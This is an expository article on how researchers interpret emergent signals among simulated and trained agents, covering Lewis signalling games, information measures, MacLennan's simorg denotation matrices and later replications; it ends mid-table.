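# Interpreting the Meaning of Emergent Signals in Evolved and Trained Agents

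## Signals, agents and the question of what a signal means

An emergent signal is one that artificial agents come to use as they evolve or train together, without a designer specifying its use. The agents may be programs a few rules long or neural networks with millions of parameters. The experimenter supplies a task, a channel through which one agent can affect another, and some reward for success. Many groups develop a code that works, but researchers still have to interpret it, since nobody defined what its signals mean. Research on this problem draws on philosophy, where David Lewis framed the basic model in 1969, the study of animal behaviour, artificial-life experiments from around 1990 and, since the mid-2010s, deep learning.

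Most of this work shares one set-up. A sender observes a situation that the receiver cannot observe and emits a signal, which may be a symbol, a string of numbers or a movement. The receiver detects the signal and acts, and both agents gain if the act suits the situation. Simpson (2021), in *Essays on Communication*, gives an example from the Watergate affair. When the reporter Bob Woodward needed to meet his informant, he moved a potted plant from one side of his balcony to the other. The informant drove past, saw the plant and went to an agreed garage. Woodward's need to meet was the situation, the plant's position was the signal, and the trip to the garage was the act. Either side of the balcony could have signalled a meeting, as long as both men followed the same rule.

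### The smallest signalling game

Lewis turned this arrangement into a game. *Signals* (Skyrms, 2008), a draft of a book on how signalling evolves, begins with the smallest version. A fair coin picks one of two situations, A or B. The sender sees the situation and emits one of two signals, x or y. The receiver sees only the signal and performs one of two acts, a or b. Act a is right in situation A and act b is right in situation B. Both agents get 1 if the act is right and 0 if it is wrong.

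A sender's rule assigns a signal to each situation, and a receiver's rule assigns an act to each signal. The sender and receiver each have four possible rules, and the table gives the average payoff for every pairing.

| Sender's rule | x→a, y→b | x→b, y→a | always a | always b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→x, B→y | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| A→y, B→x | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| always x | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| always y | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

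Two pairings succeed every time, and Lewis called such pairings signalling systems. In one, the sender uses x for situation A and the receiver responds with a; in the other, the sender uses x for B and the receiver responds with b. Swapping x and y turns one system into the other without changing any payoff, so an observer who intercepts an x cannot tell from its form which situation the sender saw. According to Skyrms, this symmetry makes the meaning of the signals purely conventional. He allows that some natural signals began with a resemblance or some other natural salience, and treats the symmetrical game as the worst case.

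If the receiver always performs act a, the sender loses nothing by sending signal x in every situation, and if the sender always sends x, the receiver loses nothing by ignoring it. Game theorists call this pooling. The agents emit signals, but there is no code to decipher. With three situations, the agents can also pool partially. The sender uses one signal for situation A and another for both B and C, and the receiver answers the shared signal with the act that suits C. If the situations are equally likely, the pair succeeds two times in three. Good performance alone therefore does not prove that each situation has its own signal.

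Deep-learning researchers mostly use the referential game, a variant of Lewis's game. The sender sees a target object, often a picture. The receiver sees the target among several other objects and must use the sender's signal to identify it. This choice replaces the act in Lewis's game. Objects with many properties introduce a new difficulty. If the target is a red square and the alternative is a blue circle, a signal used for red things works as well as one used for squares, and only rounds with other objects could distinguish the two.

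### How evolution and training produce a code

The simplest agent is a look-up table, a list that gives one response for each thing the agent can detect. An agent that takes both roles in the two-situation game needs four entries: its signal for A, its signal for B, its act on x and its act on y. The two perfect codes are the strings "x, y, a, b" and "y, x, b, a".

An evolutionary experiment starts with a population of random strings. Under selection, agents with more successes leave more offspring. Crossover builds an offspring's string from stretches of two parents' strings, and mutation occasionally replaces an entry at random. Crossover can do damage by mixing incompatible codes. A child that takes the first half of "x, y, a, b" and the second half of "y, x, b, a" sends by its first parent's code and responds by its second parent's. Among agents that use the first parent's code, it succeeds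 whenever it sends and fails whenever it receives.

A short calculation shows how selection settles on a code that nothing in the game prefers. Take a population of senders and another of receivers, and leave out the pooling rules. Let p be the share of senders that follow A→x, B→y, and q the share of receivers that follow x→a, y→b. Skyrms uses replicator dynamics, in which a rule's share grows at a rate equal to that share times the difference between the rule's payoff and the population average. The sender rule in question earns q, and its rival earns 1 − q. Putting these into the equation gives

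dp/dt = p(1 − p)(2q − 1),

and, by the same steps, dq/dt = q(1 − q)(2p − 1). If 60 per cent of receivers happen to use x→a, y→b, the matching senders succeed 60 per cent of the time and their rivals 40 per cent, so the matching senders spread, which in turn favours the matching receivers. Whenever p + q starts above 1 the populations end with one code, and whenever it starts below 1 they end with the other. An accident of the starting numbers decides what x will go with.

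Success is less certain in larger games or when some situations are more likely than others. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) reviews the mathematics. With two equally likely situations and all the rules allowed, almost every starting population reaches a perfect code. If B instead occurs 90 per cent of the time, a receiver that always does b is right just as often. Senders then have no reason to discriminate, and some starting populations stay in that state permanently. With three situations, even equally likely ones, some populations stall in the half-way codes described above. A little mutation sometimes dislodges them.

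Training works through changes within a single pair of agents instead of births and deaths. *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling* notes that payoffs drive both processes, through fitness in evolution and reinforcement in training. A simple form of reinforcement uses urns. The sender has one urn for each situation, with balls marked x and y, and the receiver has one urn for each signal, with balls marked a and b. Each agent draws a ball from the urn for the current situation or signal and does what is marked on it. After a success, each returns the ball and adds another of the same kind. If every urn starts with one ball of each kind, a single success in situation A with signal x raises the chance of x in A from 1/2 to 2/3. Barrett (2006) found that this learning method always approaches a perfect code with two situations but can stall in pooling codes with more.

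A neural network computes the responses that a table would list. Each of its units multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The weights stop changing when training ends, but the units' outputs, called activations, change with every input. A reader can find an agent's response in a table by looking up the row, but a large network has no such row because each weight affects many responses.

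A model with one weight per agent is enough to show how training works. Situation A is coded as +1 and B as −1. The sender has a weight w and emits x with probability σ(w) in A and σ(−w) in B, where σ(w) = 1/(1 + e^(−w)) turns any number into a probability. The receiver has a weight v, reads x as +1 and y as −1, and chooses a with probability σ(v) after x and σ(−v) after y. If p = σ(w) and q = σ(v), the pair's expected success is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Gradient training moves each weight in the direction that raises expected success, by an amount proportional to the slope. For w the slope is p(1 − p)(2q − 1), the same expression that selection gave above. The agents share one code when both weights are large and positive, and the other when both are large and negative. Someone who inspects only the sender and finds that w is positive can tell that x goes with A, but not whether the receiver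 will respond to x by choosing a.

Networks of useful size have many more weights, and a choice between separate symbols has no gradient. Researchers therefore estimate the gradient from rewards over many rounds, or replace the choice with a smooth approximation during training. *Maynard Smith revisited* points out a different limit in replicator models, which is that the modeller fixes the list of strategies beforehand, so no others can appear. That limit makes interpretation easy because the modeller knows every possible code before the run begins, which is not guaranteed with trained networks.

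### Measuring how much a signal carries

Information theory supplies the standard measure of how closely signals and situations go together. Entropy is the average uncertainty about an outcome, in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and p is the probability of each. For two equally likely situations H is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin. Mutual information is the entropy of the situation minus the average entropy that remains once the signal is known. Under either perfect code nothing remains, so the signal carries 1 bit. Under pooling the whole bit remains and the signal carries 0.

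A noisy sender's signals carry an intermediate amount of information. Suppose A and B are equally likely, and the sender emits x in nine out of ten A situations and y in nine out of ten B situations. After an x, the probabilities of A and B are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy has fallen from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the signal carries about 0.53 bits. This amount also depends on how often each situation occurs. If A occurs nine times in ten, there are only 0.47 bits of uncertainty to begin with, and even a flawless code can carry no more than that.

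Both perfect codes score 1 bit, so we can't tell from the score which signal goes with which situation. Font and Carazo (2010) argue in *Animals in translation* that, for animal signals too, the measure gives the amount of information but not what the information is about. They add that the amount depends on how the observer divides up the behaviour. An animal that draws finer distinctions than the observer may transmit more information than the observer counts. This is hardly a problem in the two-situation game, where the experimenter wrote the list of situations, but it becomes one as soon as the sender looks at pictures.

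A worse problem arises in the pairings that score zero in the payoff table. If the sender follows A→x, B→y and the receiver follows x→b, y→a, the receiver does the wrong thing every time. Yet the signal carries a full bit about the situation and, as Skyrms observes, a full bit about the coming act, so anyone who measured only bits would conclude that the pair communicates well. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) likewise observes that a signal has the same informational content whether the receiver responds with the best act or the worst.

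### Three questions in one

Amphaeris, Blumstein and colleagues (2023), in *A multifaceted framework to establish the presence of meaning in non-human communication*, reviewed work on meaning across several disciplines and found no agreed definition of the word. For artificial agents, much of the trouble comes from treating three questions as one. "What does x mean?" can mean "What does x occur with?", which depends on the sender's rule and on how often each situation occurs. It can also mean "What does the receiver do with x?" or "What is x for?", where the last question is about which past successes kept the agents using x.

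In a perfect two-situation code, the answers agree. The signal x goes with A, leads to a, and stays in use because doing a in A succeeded, so one word can cover all three facts. In the mismatched pair, x goes with A and leads to b, but it has no function, because no success ever sustained it. The answers can also differ for a signal that succeeds. Shea and colleagues mention the vervet monkey's snake call, which sends other monkeys running for cover. Most calls may be false alarms, so that the call usually occurs when there is no snake, while the rare occasions with a snake explain why the monkeys keep calling and running. Philosophical theories of content differ over which of these facts determines what the call means.

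Students of animal behaviour faced the same problem decades earlier. The ethologist W. J. Smith proposed two lexicons for each species, one for senders and one for receivers. In his chapter of the collection *Animal Communication*, Smith (1968) uses "message" for what the sender encodes in a signal and "meaning" for what the receiver takes from it. He identifies the message by looking for what the sender's activities have in common each time it signals. The observer infers the meaning from the receiver's response, and this meaning depends on the context as well as on the signal.

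One of Smith's cases is a call of the eastern kingbird. A male gives it when he stops flying on patrol, mates give it as they approach each other, and a female gives it as she leaves an unguarded nest. Smith took the message to be what these situations share, some conflict over whether to move. The meaning depends on the listener. He suggests that an unpaired female may take the patrolling male's call as a reason to approach, and a rival male may take it as a reason to keep out unless he is ready to fight. Young herring gulls have a wheezing call that gets adults to feed them. In their first winter, they make the same call beside an adult that is guarding food, and it attracts other gulls until the adult can no longer keep them off. On Smith's account, the message is the same, but the meaning has changed from "feed the caller" to something like "there is food here". He treats function as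 separate from message and meaning, because a call can benefit the sender and the receiver in different ways.

Smith ties a signal's message to the sender's own state rather than to what the sender saw, so the message of a honeybee's dance may be what the dancer has been doing, not where the flowers are. Font and Carazo reject the idea of messages almost entirely. They argue that senders signal because they benefit from receivers' reactions, and that receivers extract whatever they can use, so animal signals have meaning but probably no message. This argument is strongest when the interests of sender and receiver conflict. In Lewis's game, where the two share every payoff, "message" can simply mean whatever regularly accompanies the sending of a signal, without implying that the sender wishes to inform.

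Smith had to infer both lexicons from outside. He could watch a kingbird call but could not see the conflict he attributed to it, and he conceded that many of the meanings he listed needed further research to verify. With artificial agents, the internal states are open to inspection. MacLennan (1992), in *Synthetic Ethology*, an early report of signalling among simulated organisms, counts "complete access" to their structure among the method's advantages. An experimenter can print every rule and weight, record every activation, and replay an exchange with a single signal changed. This access raises the question of what is left to interpret.

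## The denotation matrix: counting which signal goes with which situation

MacLennan first interpreted his simulated organisms' signals using what he called a denotation matrix. It tallies which symbol went with which situation each time one organism appeared to communicate with another. Although he could inspect every part of the organisms, the matrix requires no information about their internal workings.

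### A world of eight situations and eight symbols

Each of MacLennan's populations has 100 organisms, which he calls simorgs. Each simorg is in one of eight situations, numbered 0 to 7, which no other simorg can detect. They share a space that holds one symbol at a time, also numbered 0 to 7, which any simorg can read or replace. The program does not link symbols to situations, even when they have the same number.

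A simorg has no memory and no fixed role as sender or receiver. On its turn, it looks up its response in a table of 64 entries, one for each combination of the current symbol and its own situation. Each entry is either a symbol to emit or an act to perform. An act succeeds if its number matches the situation of the most recent emitter, in which case the actor and that emitter get a point each. Suppose a simorg in situation 6 emits symbol 4. If the next simorg is in situation 2 and its entry for symbol 4 and situation 2 is "act 6", both score. The symbol stays in the shared space until a simorg replaces it, so the emitter can keep scoring as more simorgs respond.

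The simorgs take turns in a fixed order. After each has had ten turns, the program draws new situations at random. Five of these rounds make a major cycle. At the end of a major cycle, two simorgs breed, one dies, and the child takes the dead simorg's place. High scorers are more likely to breed, and low scorers are more likely to die. MacLennan first tried always breeding the best two and removing the worst, but never saw communication evolve. He suspects that the first simorgs to communicate do worse than good guessers, so they need some luck to have offspring.

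Simorgs that guess score 6.25 on average in a major cycle. Each has 50 turns, and if its table is random, about 25 of them are acts. One act in eight is right by luck, which makes 3.125 successes per simorg. Each success gives a point to two simorgs, so the average score is twice that.

To test whether the simorgs did better than guessing, MacLennan ran the same starting population twice. In the control run, the program kept overwriting the shared space with random symbols, which made communication impossible, and the average score fluctuated around 6.25 for 5,000 major cycles. In the other run, the program left the symbols alone, and the score reached 11.5, rising more than 50 times as fast as in the control. This ratio varies between experiments. When MacLennan repeated the work with Gordon Burghardt in 1993, it was about 26, according to the abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation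 Bibliography.

The comparison follows from Burghardt's 1970 definition, under which communication occurs when one organism produces a signal and another's response to it benefits the signaller or its group. The definition doesn't depend on what a simorg intends, which would be hard to establish. It also influenced what MacLennan chose to count.

### Filling in the matrix

The matrix has a row for each symbol and a column for each situation. Whenever a simorg's act succeeds, the program adds one to the cell for the current symbol and the emitter's situation. These are the counts from the last 50 major cycles of the run with communication.

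| Symbol | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 695 | 5,749 | 0 | 1,157 | 0 | 2,054 | 101 | 0 | 9,756 |
| 1 | 4,242 | 11 | 1,702 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5,956 |
| 2 | 855 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 603 | 862 | 20 | 2,340 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,003 | 430 | 0 | 1,091 | 2,524 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,756 | 464 | 3,220 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 548 | 0 | 817 | 0 | 1,405 |
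| 6 | 1,089 | 90 | 1 | 281 | 346 | 268 | 0 | 62 | 2,137 |
| 7 | 0 | 201 | 0 | 288 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 491 |
| Total | 6,881 | 6,051 | 1,743 | 1,726 | 1,897 | 3,355 | 4,539 | 1,637 | 27,829 |

If the simorgs used symbols at random, all 64 cells would hold similar numbers. If they had a perfect one-to-one code, each row and each column would have a single non-zero cell. The real matrix is somewhere between the two. More than half of its cells are empty, but every symbol goes with at least two situations.

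MacLennan measures how far a matrix is from uniform in two ways. The first is the coefficient of variation, V, which is the standard deviation of the cells divided by their mean. It is 0 for a uniform matrix. For a one-to-one code with N symbols and N situations it is √(N − 1), or 2.65 when N is 8. The second is the entropy H of the whole matrix, treating each cell's share of the total as a probability. A uniform 8-by-8 matrix has 64 equally likely cells and an entropy of log₂ 64 = 6 bits. A one-to-one code has 8 equally likely cells and an entropy of 3 bits. To make runs comparable he rescales the entropy into a measure of disorder:

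disorder = H / log₂ N − 1.

This gives 1 for a uniform matrix, 0 for a one-to-one code and −1 for a matrix with all its counts in one cell, which he calls overstructured. The matrix above has V = 2.27, H = 3.92 and a disorder of 0.31. The control has V = 0.41, H = 5.87 and a disorder of 0.96.

These statistics can mislead because they depend only on the values in the cells, not their positions. Suppose the simorgs used symbol 0 for everything and succeeded equally often in all eight situations. The matrix would have one full row and seven empty ones, but its eight nonzero cells would still be equal, so V would be 2.65, H would be 3 bits and the disorder would be 0, the same as for a perfect code.

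Crumpton (1994), in *Evolution of Two Symbol Signals by Simulated Organisms*, noticed this problem when he extended MacLennan's experiment to signals made of two symbols. He also varied the number of internal states, which give a simorg some memory. Populations with two internal states had an average entropy of 3.10 bits, close to the ideal of 3, while those with four states had 4.97. By entropy alone, the two-state populations had a much better code. But they relied on only about three pairs of symbols to cover the eight situations, while the four-state populations relied on about four.

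### What the rows and columns add

Mutual information does separate the full row from the perfect code. It can be computed from the matrix as

I = H(symbol) + H(situation) − H,

where the first two terms are the entropies of the row totals and the column totals. A perfect code gives 3 + 3 − 3 = 3 bits. The single full row, a case of pooling, gives 0 + 3 − 3 = 0 bits.

Mutual information, which MacLennan's paper does not report, can be calculated from his counts. For the run with communication, it is the entropy of the symbols (2.585 bits) plus that of the situations (2.775) minus their joint entropy (3.916), or about 1.44 bits. Knowing the symbol therefore removes roughly half of the uncertainty about the situation. The reduction varies considerably by symbol, with 0.59 bits of uncertainty remaining after symbol 4 and 2.03 after symbol 6.

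Those two symbols also show why it matters whether one reads the matrix by row or by column. Symbol 4 occurs 2,756 times with situation 6 and 464 times with situation 7, so 86 per cent of its recorded uses go with situation 6. In the column for situation 6, symbol 4 accounts for 61 per cent of the successes. Symbol 4 therefore pairs with situation 6 either way, but the pairing for symbol 6 depends on the direction of reading. Symbol 6 occurs most often with situation 0, which accounts for 51 per cent of its uses. Simorgs in situation 0, however, had 62 per cent of their successes with symbol 1 and only 16 per cent with symbol 6. A dictionary from symbols to situations would therefore translate symbol 6 as situation 0, while a dictionary from situations to symbols would translate situation 0 as symbol 1.

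MacLennan reads a row as a symbol's meaning and a column as its message, in the ethologists' sense of those words. On this view, the mismatch over symbol 6 is a small example of senders and receivers attaching different significance to the same signal.

The matrix can't support that interpretation. It counts only successes, in which the act matches the emitter's situation by definition. If symbol 6 occurred with situation 0, the receiver did act 0. The row and column percentages come from the same joint events and differ because some symbols and situations occur more often than others. Situation 0 has 6,881 successes, so the 1,089 that involve symbol 6 are a small part of its column even though they are half of symbol 6's row. Simorgs may well have used symbols differently as senders and as receivers, and their tables allow it, but a count of successes couldn't show it.

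### Why the control matrix is not uniform

The control run should show what a matrix looks like without communication. Its mutual information is 3.000 + 2.870 − 5.868, or about 0.002 bits, which is effectively zero. But its entropy is 5.87 bits rather than 6, almost entirely because the column totals are uneven. Situation 3 has 2,884 successes and situation 7 has only 669, although the program drew all eight situations equally often.

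MacLennan traces this to what he calls pseudo-cooperation. A simorg's table can make it emit in some situations and act in the others. If most simorgs emit only in situations 0, 3 and 5, the last emitter was probably in one of those three, so a simorg that always guesses among them will be right more often than one time in eight, even if it ignores the symbol. Selection can favour this arrangement even when every symbol is random, which explains why the average score rose slightly in the control runs.

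The possible gain is large. Suppose all simorgs emit in the same k situations and otherwise guess one of those k. A simorg then acts on a fraction 1 − k/8 of its 50 turns and is right one time in k. Because each success pays two simorgs, the average score is

100 × (1 − k/8) / k.

For k = 3 this is 20.8, and MacLennan reports four simulations that reached 20, 29, 21 and 23. He also changed the scoring so that an act could match any other simorg's situation, not just the last emitter's. This removed the advantage of guessing the emitters' favourite situations, and the upward trend disappeared. Together, the two checks are good evidence of pseudo-cooperation.

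For k = 1 the formula gives 87.5, which MacLennan reports as the highest score that a population of identical simorgs can reach without learning. Noble and Cliff (1996), in *On Simulating the Evolution of Communication*, describe the strategy behind it, in which all simorgs always perform the same act except in the one matching situation, where they emit. All the successes then fall in a single column, or in a single cell if the simorgs emit only one symbol. The mutual information is therefore zero, even though no population in this world can score higher. The run with communication scored 11.5, about half of what pseudo-cooperation over three situations can earn. So a high score doesn't show that simorgs are communicating. The evidence for communication is the difference between two runs that began with the same population.

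Learning can also make score and information diverge. In a third run, MacLennan let a simorg that had just failed replace the table entry it had used with the act that would have been right. Its children did not inherit the correction. The table below compares the three runs, with mutual information again calculated from MacLennan's counts.

| | Random symbols | Communication | Communication and learning |
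|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in last 50 major cycles | 15,554 | 27,829 | 140,113 |
| Coefficient of variation V | 0.41 | 2.27 | 2.17 |
| Entropy H (bits) | 5.87 | 3.92 | 4.21 |
| Disorder | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.00 | 1.44 | 0.63 |

With learning, the simorgs succeeded five times as often, but their symbols carried less than half as much information about the situation. This is probably because a corrected simorg often meets the same symbol in the same situation several times before the next random draw, so it can score up to nine more times from one correction. The average score started at about 45, before selection could have any effect. Many of those successes came from recent corrections rather than from a code the population shared.

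### Structure from random symbols

A programming error explains why the control's mutual information was almost exactly zero. Crumpton rewrote MacLennan's program from the published description and got similar matrices when communication was possible. When communication was impossible, his matrices had far more structure than MacLennan's. He then examined the original program and found that, in the control condition, it replaced the random symbol with a new one after a simorg had chosen its act but before the matrix recorded the success. The recorded symbol was therefore not the one the simorg had responded to, so the rows of the control matrix had to look alike whatever the simorgs were doing.

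Crumpton's corrected control had an entropy of 4.95 bits. Noble and Cliff also wrote their own programs, and their control runs averaged 4.96. Crumpton's published counts give a mutual information of about 0.61 bits, in a run where every symbol was noise. Of the 937 successes recorded with symbol 7, 690 (74 per cent) were with the situation he numbers 8. By MacLennan's way of reading a row, symbol 7 "usually means" situation 8, even though it had no connection with any emitter's situation.

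Crumpton attributes the structure to genetic drift, the random change that accumulates as some simorgs happen to leave more descendants than others. At the start of a run, each of the eight acts appeared about 400 times in the population's tables. By the end, the rarest act appeared 141 times and the most common 691. The most common acts also had the largest column totals in the matrix, a strong correlation (R² = 0.94). Drift accounts for the uneven columns but doesn't by itself explain why particular symbols go with particular situations.

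A denotation matrix that counts only successes can make a random signal look like a perfect code. In the two-situation game, suppose the receiver follows the rule x→a, y→b, and a coin toss picks the signal regardless of the situation. The four combinations of situation and signal are then equally likely. The receiver is right when x occurs in A or y occurs in B, and wrong in the other two cases, which the matrix leaves out. The remaining counts form a perfect diagonal with a mutual information of 1 bit, although the signal carried no information about the situation.

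The same thing happens with eight symbols. When symbols are random, the count in a cell depends on how often the symbol came up, how often emitters were in that situation, and how often simorgs responded to that symbol with the matching act. Only the last factor links a symbol to a situation, and it measures how receivers behave. Drift gave Crumpton's simorgs a shared habit of doing act 8 after symbol 7, and the matrix counted the times when that act happened to match the emitter's situation.

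The 1.44 bits from MacLennan's run with communication therefore need a different baseline. They are well above 0.61, though the two figures come from different populations and Crumpton published only one such matrix. The difference in score between the two runs, which the recording error didn't affect, is better evidence that the simorgs communicated, but it can't show which symbol went with which situation.

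### Is the matrix irreducible?

MacLennan makes the strong claim that the matrix is an "irreducible description" of the message and meaning of every symbol. Symbol 4 goes with situation 7 in 14 per cent of its recorded uses (he writes 16 per cent at one point, but his counts give 14), and he insists that this is part of what symbol 4 means in that population. Saying that it really means situation 6 and that the rest is noise would misrepresent the code.

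This view is partly right. The 464 uses of symbol 4 with situation 7 were successful communications, not failed attempts to signal situation 6. Each one earned two simorgs a point and so affected who bred. The channel also had no noise, since every simorg detected the current symbol perfectly. A dictionary that matched each symbol only to its most frequent situation would be wrong for 39 per cent of the successes in the matrix.

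But a success can be an accident. The control run produced 15,554 successes without any communication, an average of 243 per cell. Some of the 464 may have come from simorgs that would have done act 7 whatever the last emitter's situation was. The same doubt applies to the large entries, as the 690 in Crumpton's control show. More evidence is needed to justify calling the smaller entries either noise or meaning.

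The counts also look like stronger evidence than they are. A simorg without learning always responds the same way to the same symbol in the same situation, and it gets ten turns before the situations change. One emission can therefore produce several successes from one simorg, and more from its neighbours. The matrix doesn't show whether 464 successes came from hundreds of emissions or a few dozen.

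"Irreducible" could also mean that nothing more basic explains the matrix, and in that sense the claim is false. The 100 tables, the order of turns and the random draws together produce the matrix. MacLennan accepts that the tables contain facts the matrix lacks. He suggests that symbol 4's two uses might belong to two subpopulations of unequal size, or that a single population might use the symbol for both situations, and he says that only a closer analysis of the simorgs could show which. He has shown that no shorter summary preserves all the counts, which leaves open whether they are the right counts to keep.

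### Failures, individuals and context

The totals confirm that the matrix leaves out every failure. Each success pays two points, so if the matrix counts only successes, the average score should be twice its total divided by 5,000 (100 simorgs times 50 major cycles). For the three runs this gives 6.2, 11.1 and 56.0, close to the scores of about 6.25, 11.5 and 55 that MacLennan reports.

In the run with communication, the matrix includes only 27,829 of the 250,000 turns, about 11 per cent, that the simorgs took over 50 major cycles. The rest were emissions or failed acts, and the matrix doesn't show how many there were of each. If simorgs still acted on half their turns, as they would with random tables, then nearly four in five acts failed.

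A denotation matrix that leaves out failures would be empty for the mismatched pair in the two-situation game, because every act fails. An observer would see no code, even though the sender's behaviour is perfectly regular. Using mutual information leads to the opposite error, because the same pair scores a full bit despite never succeeding.

Two separate tables would avoid both errors. One would count how often each symbol is sent in each situation, and the other would count how often each act follows each symbol, whether or not the act succeeds. For the mismatched pair, the tables would show a consistent sender and a consistent receiver whose rules don't fit together. For the coin-toss signals, they would show no connection between situation and symbol but a perfect one between symbol and act.

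Even these tables could hide differences between simorgs if they combined the whole population. Suppose half the simorgs use x for A and y for B, the other half do the reverse, and each simorg deals only with its own half. Every exchange succeeds, but the combined matrix is uniform and its mutual information is zero. Nor can a combined matrix distinguish a symbol that two groups use differently from one that every simorg uses in both situations. MacLennan thought it quite possible that each simorg had its own dialect, which Noble and Cliff later disputed. Up to 50 new simorgs also join the population while the matrix is being filled, so a symbol whose use changed halfway through would appear to have two uses.

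The matrix also drops context. A simorg's response depends on both the symbol and its own situation, and the symbol it emits can depend on the one already in the shared space. Suppose all simorgs answer symbol 4 with act 7 when they are in situation 2 and with act 6 otherwise. If emitters use symbol 4 in both situations 6 and 7, its row will show two uses and the symbol will look ambiguous, even though each receiver's response follows an exact rule. Keeping this information would require recording the previous symbol, the emitter's situation, the new symbol and the actor's situation for each success. With eight values for each, that takes 4,096 cells instead of 64, and most of them would have too few counts to be of much use.

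Crumpton concluded that there was little more to learn from denotation matrices of whole populations. He recommended tools that would examine how each simorg reacts to each set of symbols, since these might reveal groups with different dialects and show whether symbol order mattered.

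## Reading the rules and weights of small agents

In MacLennan's matrix, symbol 4 went with situations 6 and 7, but the matrix could not show whether the population had two dialects or every simorg shared one ambiguous code. He and Burghardt also left the question open in their joint paper, but they thought anyone could find the answer in the simorgs' tables, which were all in the computer's memory. Noble and Cliff quote them as writing that "the process is completely transparent".

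Reading the tables takes more work than this suggests, because a simorg's table has no entry for what a symbol means. Noble and Cliff point out that a simorg that always answers symbol 7 with act 2 needs eight identical entries, one for each situation it might be in. If only six of the eight specify act 2, the simorg follows the rule only in those six situations. Agents that could store "act 2 after symbol 7" as a single rule would be easier to read, and Noble and Cliff suspected, but did not test, that they would also evolve faster.

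### Two dialects or one ambiguous code?

Noble and Cliff ran every condition 20 times with their own programs. The table compares their averages with MacLennan and Burghardt's figures, which come from one run per condition. Growth is the rise in average score per 10,000 major cycles.

| Condition | Entropy, original | Entropy, replication | Growth, original | Growth, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
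| Random symbols | 5.66 | 4.96 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Communication | 3.95 | 3.36 | 9.72 | 14.6 |
| Communication and learning | 3.47 | 4.45 | 37.1 | 10.6 |

The main result replicated: scores rose much faster when the simorgs could communicate. The recording error that Crumpton found probably explains the difference in entropy with random symbols. The benefit of learning did not replicate. Learning gave the fastest growth and the most structured matrix in the original, but in the replication, simorgs that could learn improved more slowly than those that could not, and their matrices had less structure.

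Noble and Cliff could not find the cause of this difference, but they found that the effect of learning depends on the order of turns. In their programs, which drew new situations every five turns rather than every ten, the fixed order let a simorg score up to four more times from one correction. When they shuffled the order on every turn, growth with learning rose to 33.7, against 18.6 for communication alone. The average final score with learning fell from 46 to 22 because the simorgs no longer got those extra points.

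The fixed order also makes dialects more plausible. The simorgs in effect sit in a ring, and each mostly receives symbols from the neighbours just before it, so opposite parts of the ring could use different codes, with mixtures in between.

To test for dialects, Noble and Cliff took each position in the table, calculated what percentage of the simorgs had identical entries there, and averaged the results. After 5,000 major cycles, the average was usually between 75 and 85 per cent. That left plenty of room for dialects, since a typical simorg could differ from the norm in ten or more of its 64 entries. After 20,000 cycles or more, the average had risen to about 99.5 per cent, but the matrices were still ambiguous. Noble and Cliff concluded that nearly the whole population shared one inefficient code.

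For the long runs, this is strong evidence against two dialects of similar size. Two such dialects would have to differ in at least one of the 64 entries, and usually in several. If the simorgs were evenly split over just one entry, the average could not exceed 99.2 per cent.

But the matrices that raised the question came from populations at 5,000 cycles, and breeding tends to make a population uniform whether or not its members communicate. With 100 simorgs, one birth per cycle and no selection, it takes an average of about 100² (10,000) births before all copies of an entry descend from a single ancestor, so the younger populations may have had dialects that later died out. The long runs do show that a matrix can be ambiguous without dialects, which makes one inefficient code the simpler explanation at 5,000 cycles too. Listing what each simorg emits in situations 6 and 7 at 5,000 cycles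 would test this directly.

### A code with one symbol

A population's symbols can have unclear meanings even when we know its rules. The strategy that achieves the maximum score of 87.5 is an example. If its one symbol is 5 and its one situation is 3, every simorg has the same table, in which the eight entries for situation 3 are "emit 5" and the other 56 are "act 3".

The simorgs in Noble and Cliff's standard runs did not reach that point, but they seemed to be moving towards it. By the end of the runs with communication alone, the most popular symbol accounted for 41 per cent of use on average, compared with the 12.5 per cent or so expected if each of the eight situations had its own symbol. Its share was higher in longer runs, and rare symbols often disappeared. Noble and Cliff also reduced the number of available symbols step by step from eight to one while keeping all eight situations.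 Overall, scores rose faster with fewer symbols, the opposite of what we would expect if simorgs did best with a symbol for every situation.

Simorgs emit symbol 5 only in situation 3, and others respond successfully with act 3, but they would perform act 3 whatever symbol they detected. Symbol 5 therefore only appears to mean situation 3. Noble and Cliff doubt that this should be called a communication system, because a symbol that is almost always present can carry little information. Emitting a symbol still affects the score, because the scoring program then makes the emitter's situation the one that later acts must match, but the program would work just as well if the simorgs could not detect symbols.

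The table could even make the simorgs look more discriminating than they need to be. Once symbol 5 is the only one in use, they never consult their entries for the other seven symbols, so selection no longer preserves those entries. Suppose the entries for symbol 2 change by chance to "act 6". Someone reading the table would find that the simorgs distinguish symbol 2 from symbol 5, which is true in that they would act differently if symbol 2 ever appeared. The table isn't enough to determine whether a difference that never affects behaviour can give symbol 5 a meaning.

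### Two weights and one sound

The smallest neural networks are nearly as easy to read as a lookup table. *Learning to Communicate* (Grim, St. Denis and Kokalis, 2002) begins with a network that has only two weights. Its 4,096 individuals stay in fixed positions on a square grid whose opposite edges join up. On every round, each of 200 food sources either stays put or moves to one of the eight neighbouring cells. An individual gains a point if a food source lands on it while its mouth is open, but gets no points for communicating. It loses 0.05 points for opening its mouth and the same for making a sound. It hears its own sounds and those of its eight neighbours one round later.

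One weight, w₁, links hearing a sound to opening the mouth. The other, w₂, links being fed to making a sound. Each input is +1 if the event happened and −1 if it did not. The network multiplies each input by its weight and responds if the result is positive. Each weight has one of eight values, from −3.5 to +3.5 in steps of 1, which gives 64 settings but only four behaviours, because only the signs of the weights affect what an individual does.

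| w₁ | w₂ | Opens its mouth | Makes a sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| negative | negative | after silence | when not fed |
| negative | positive | after silence | when fed |
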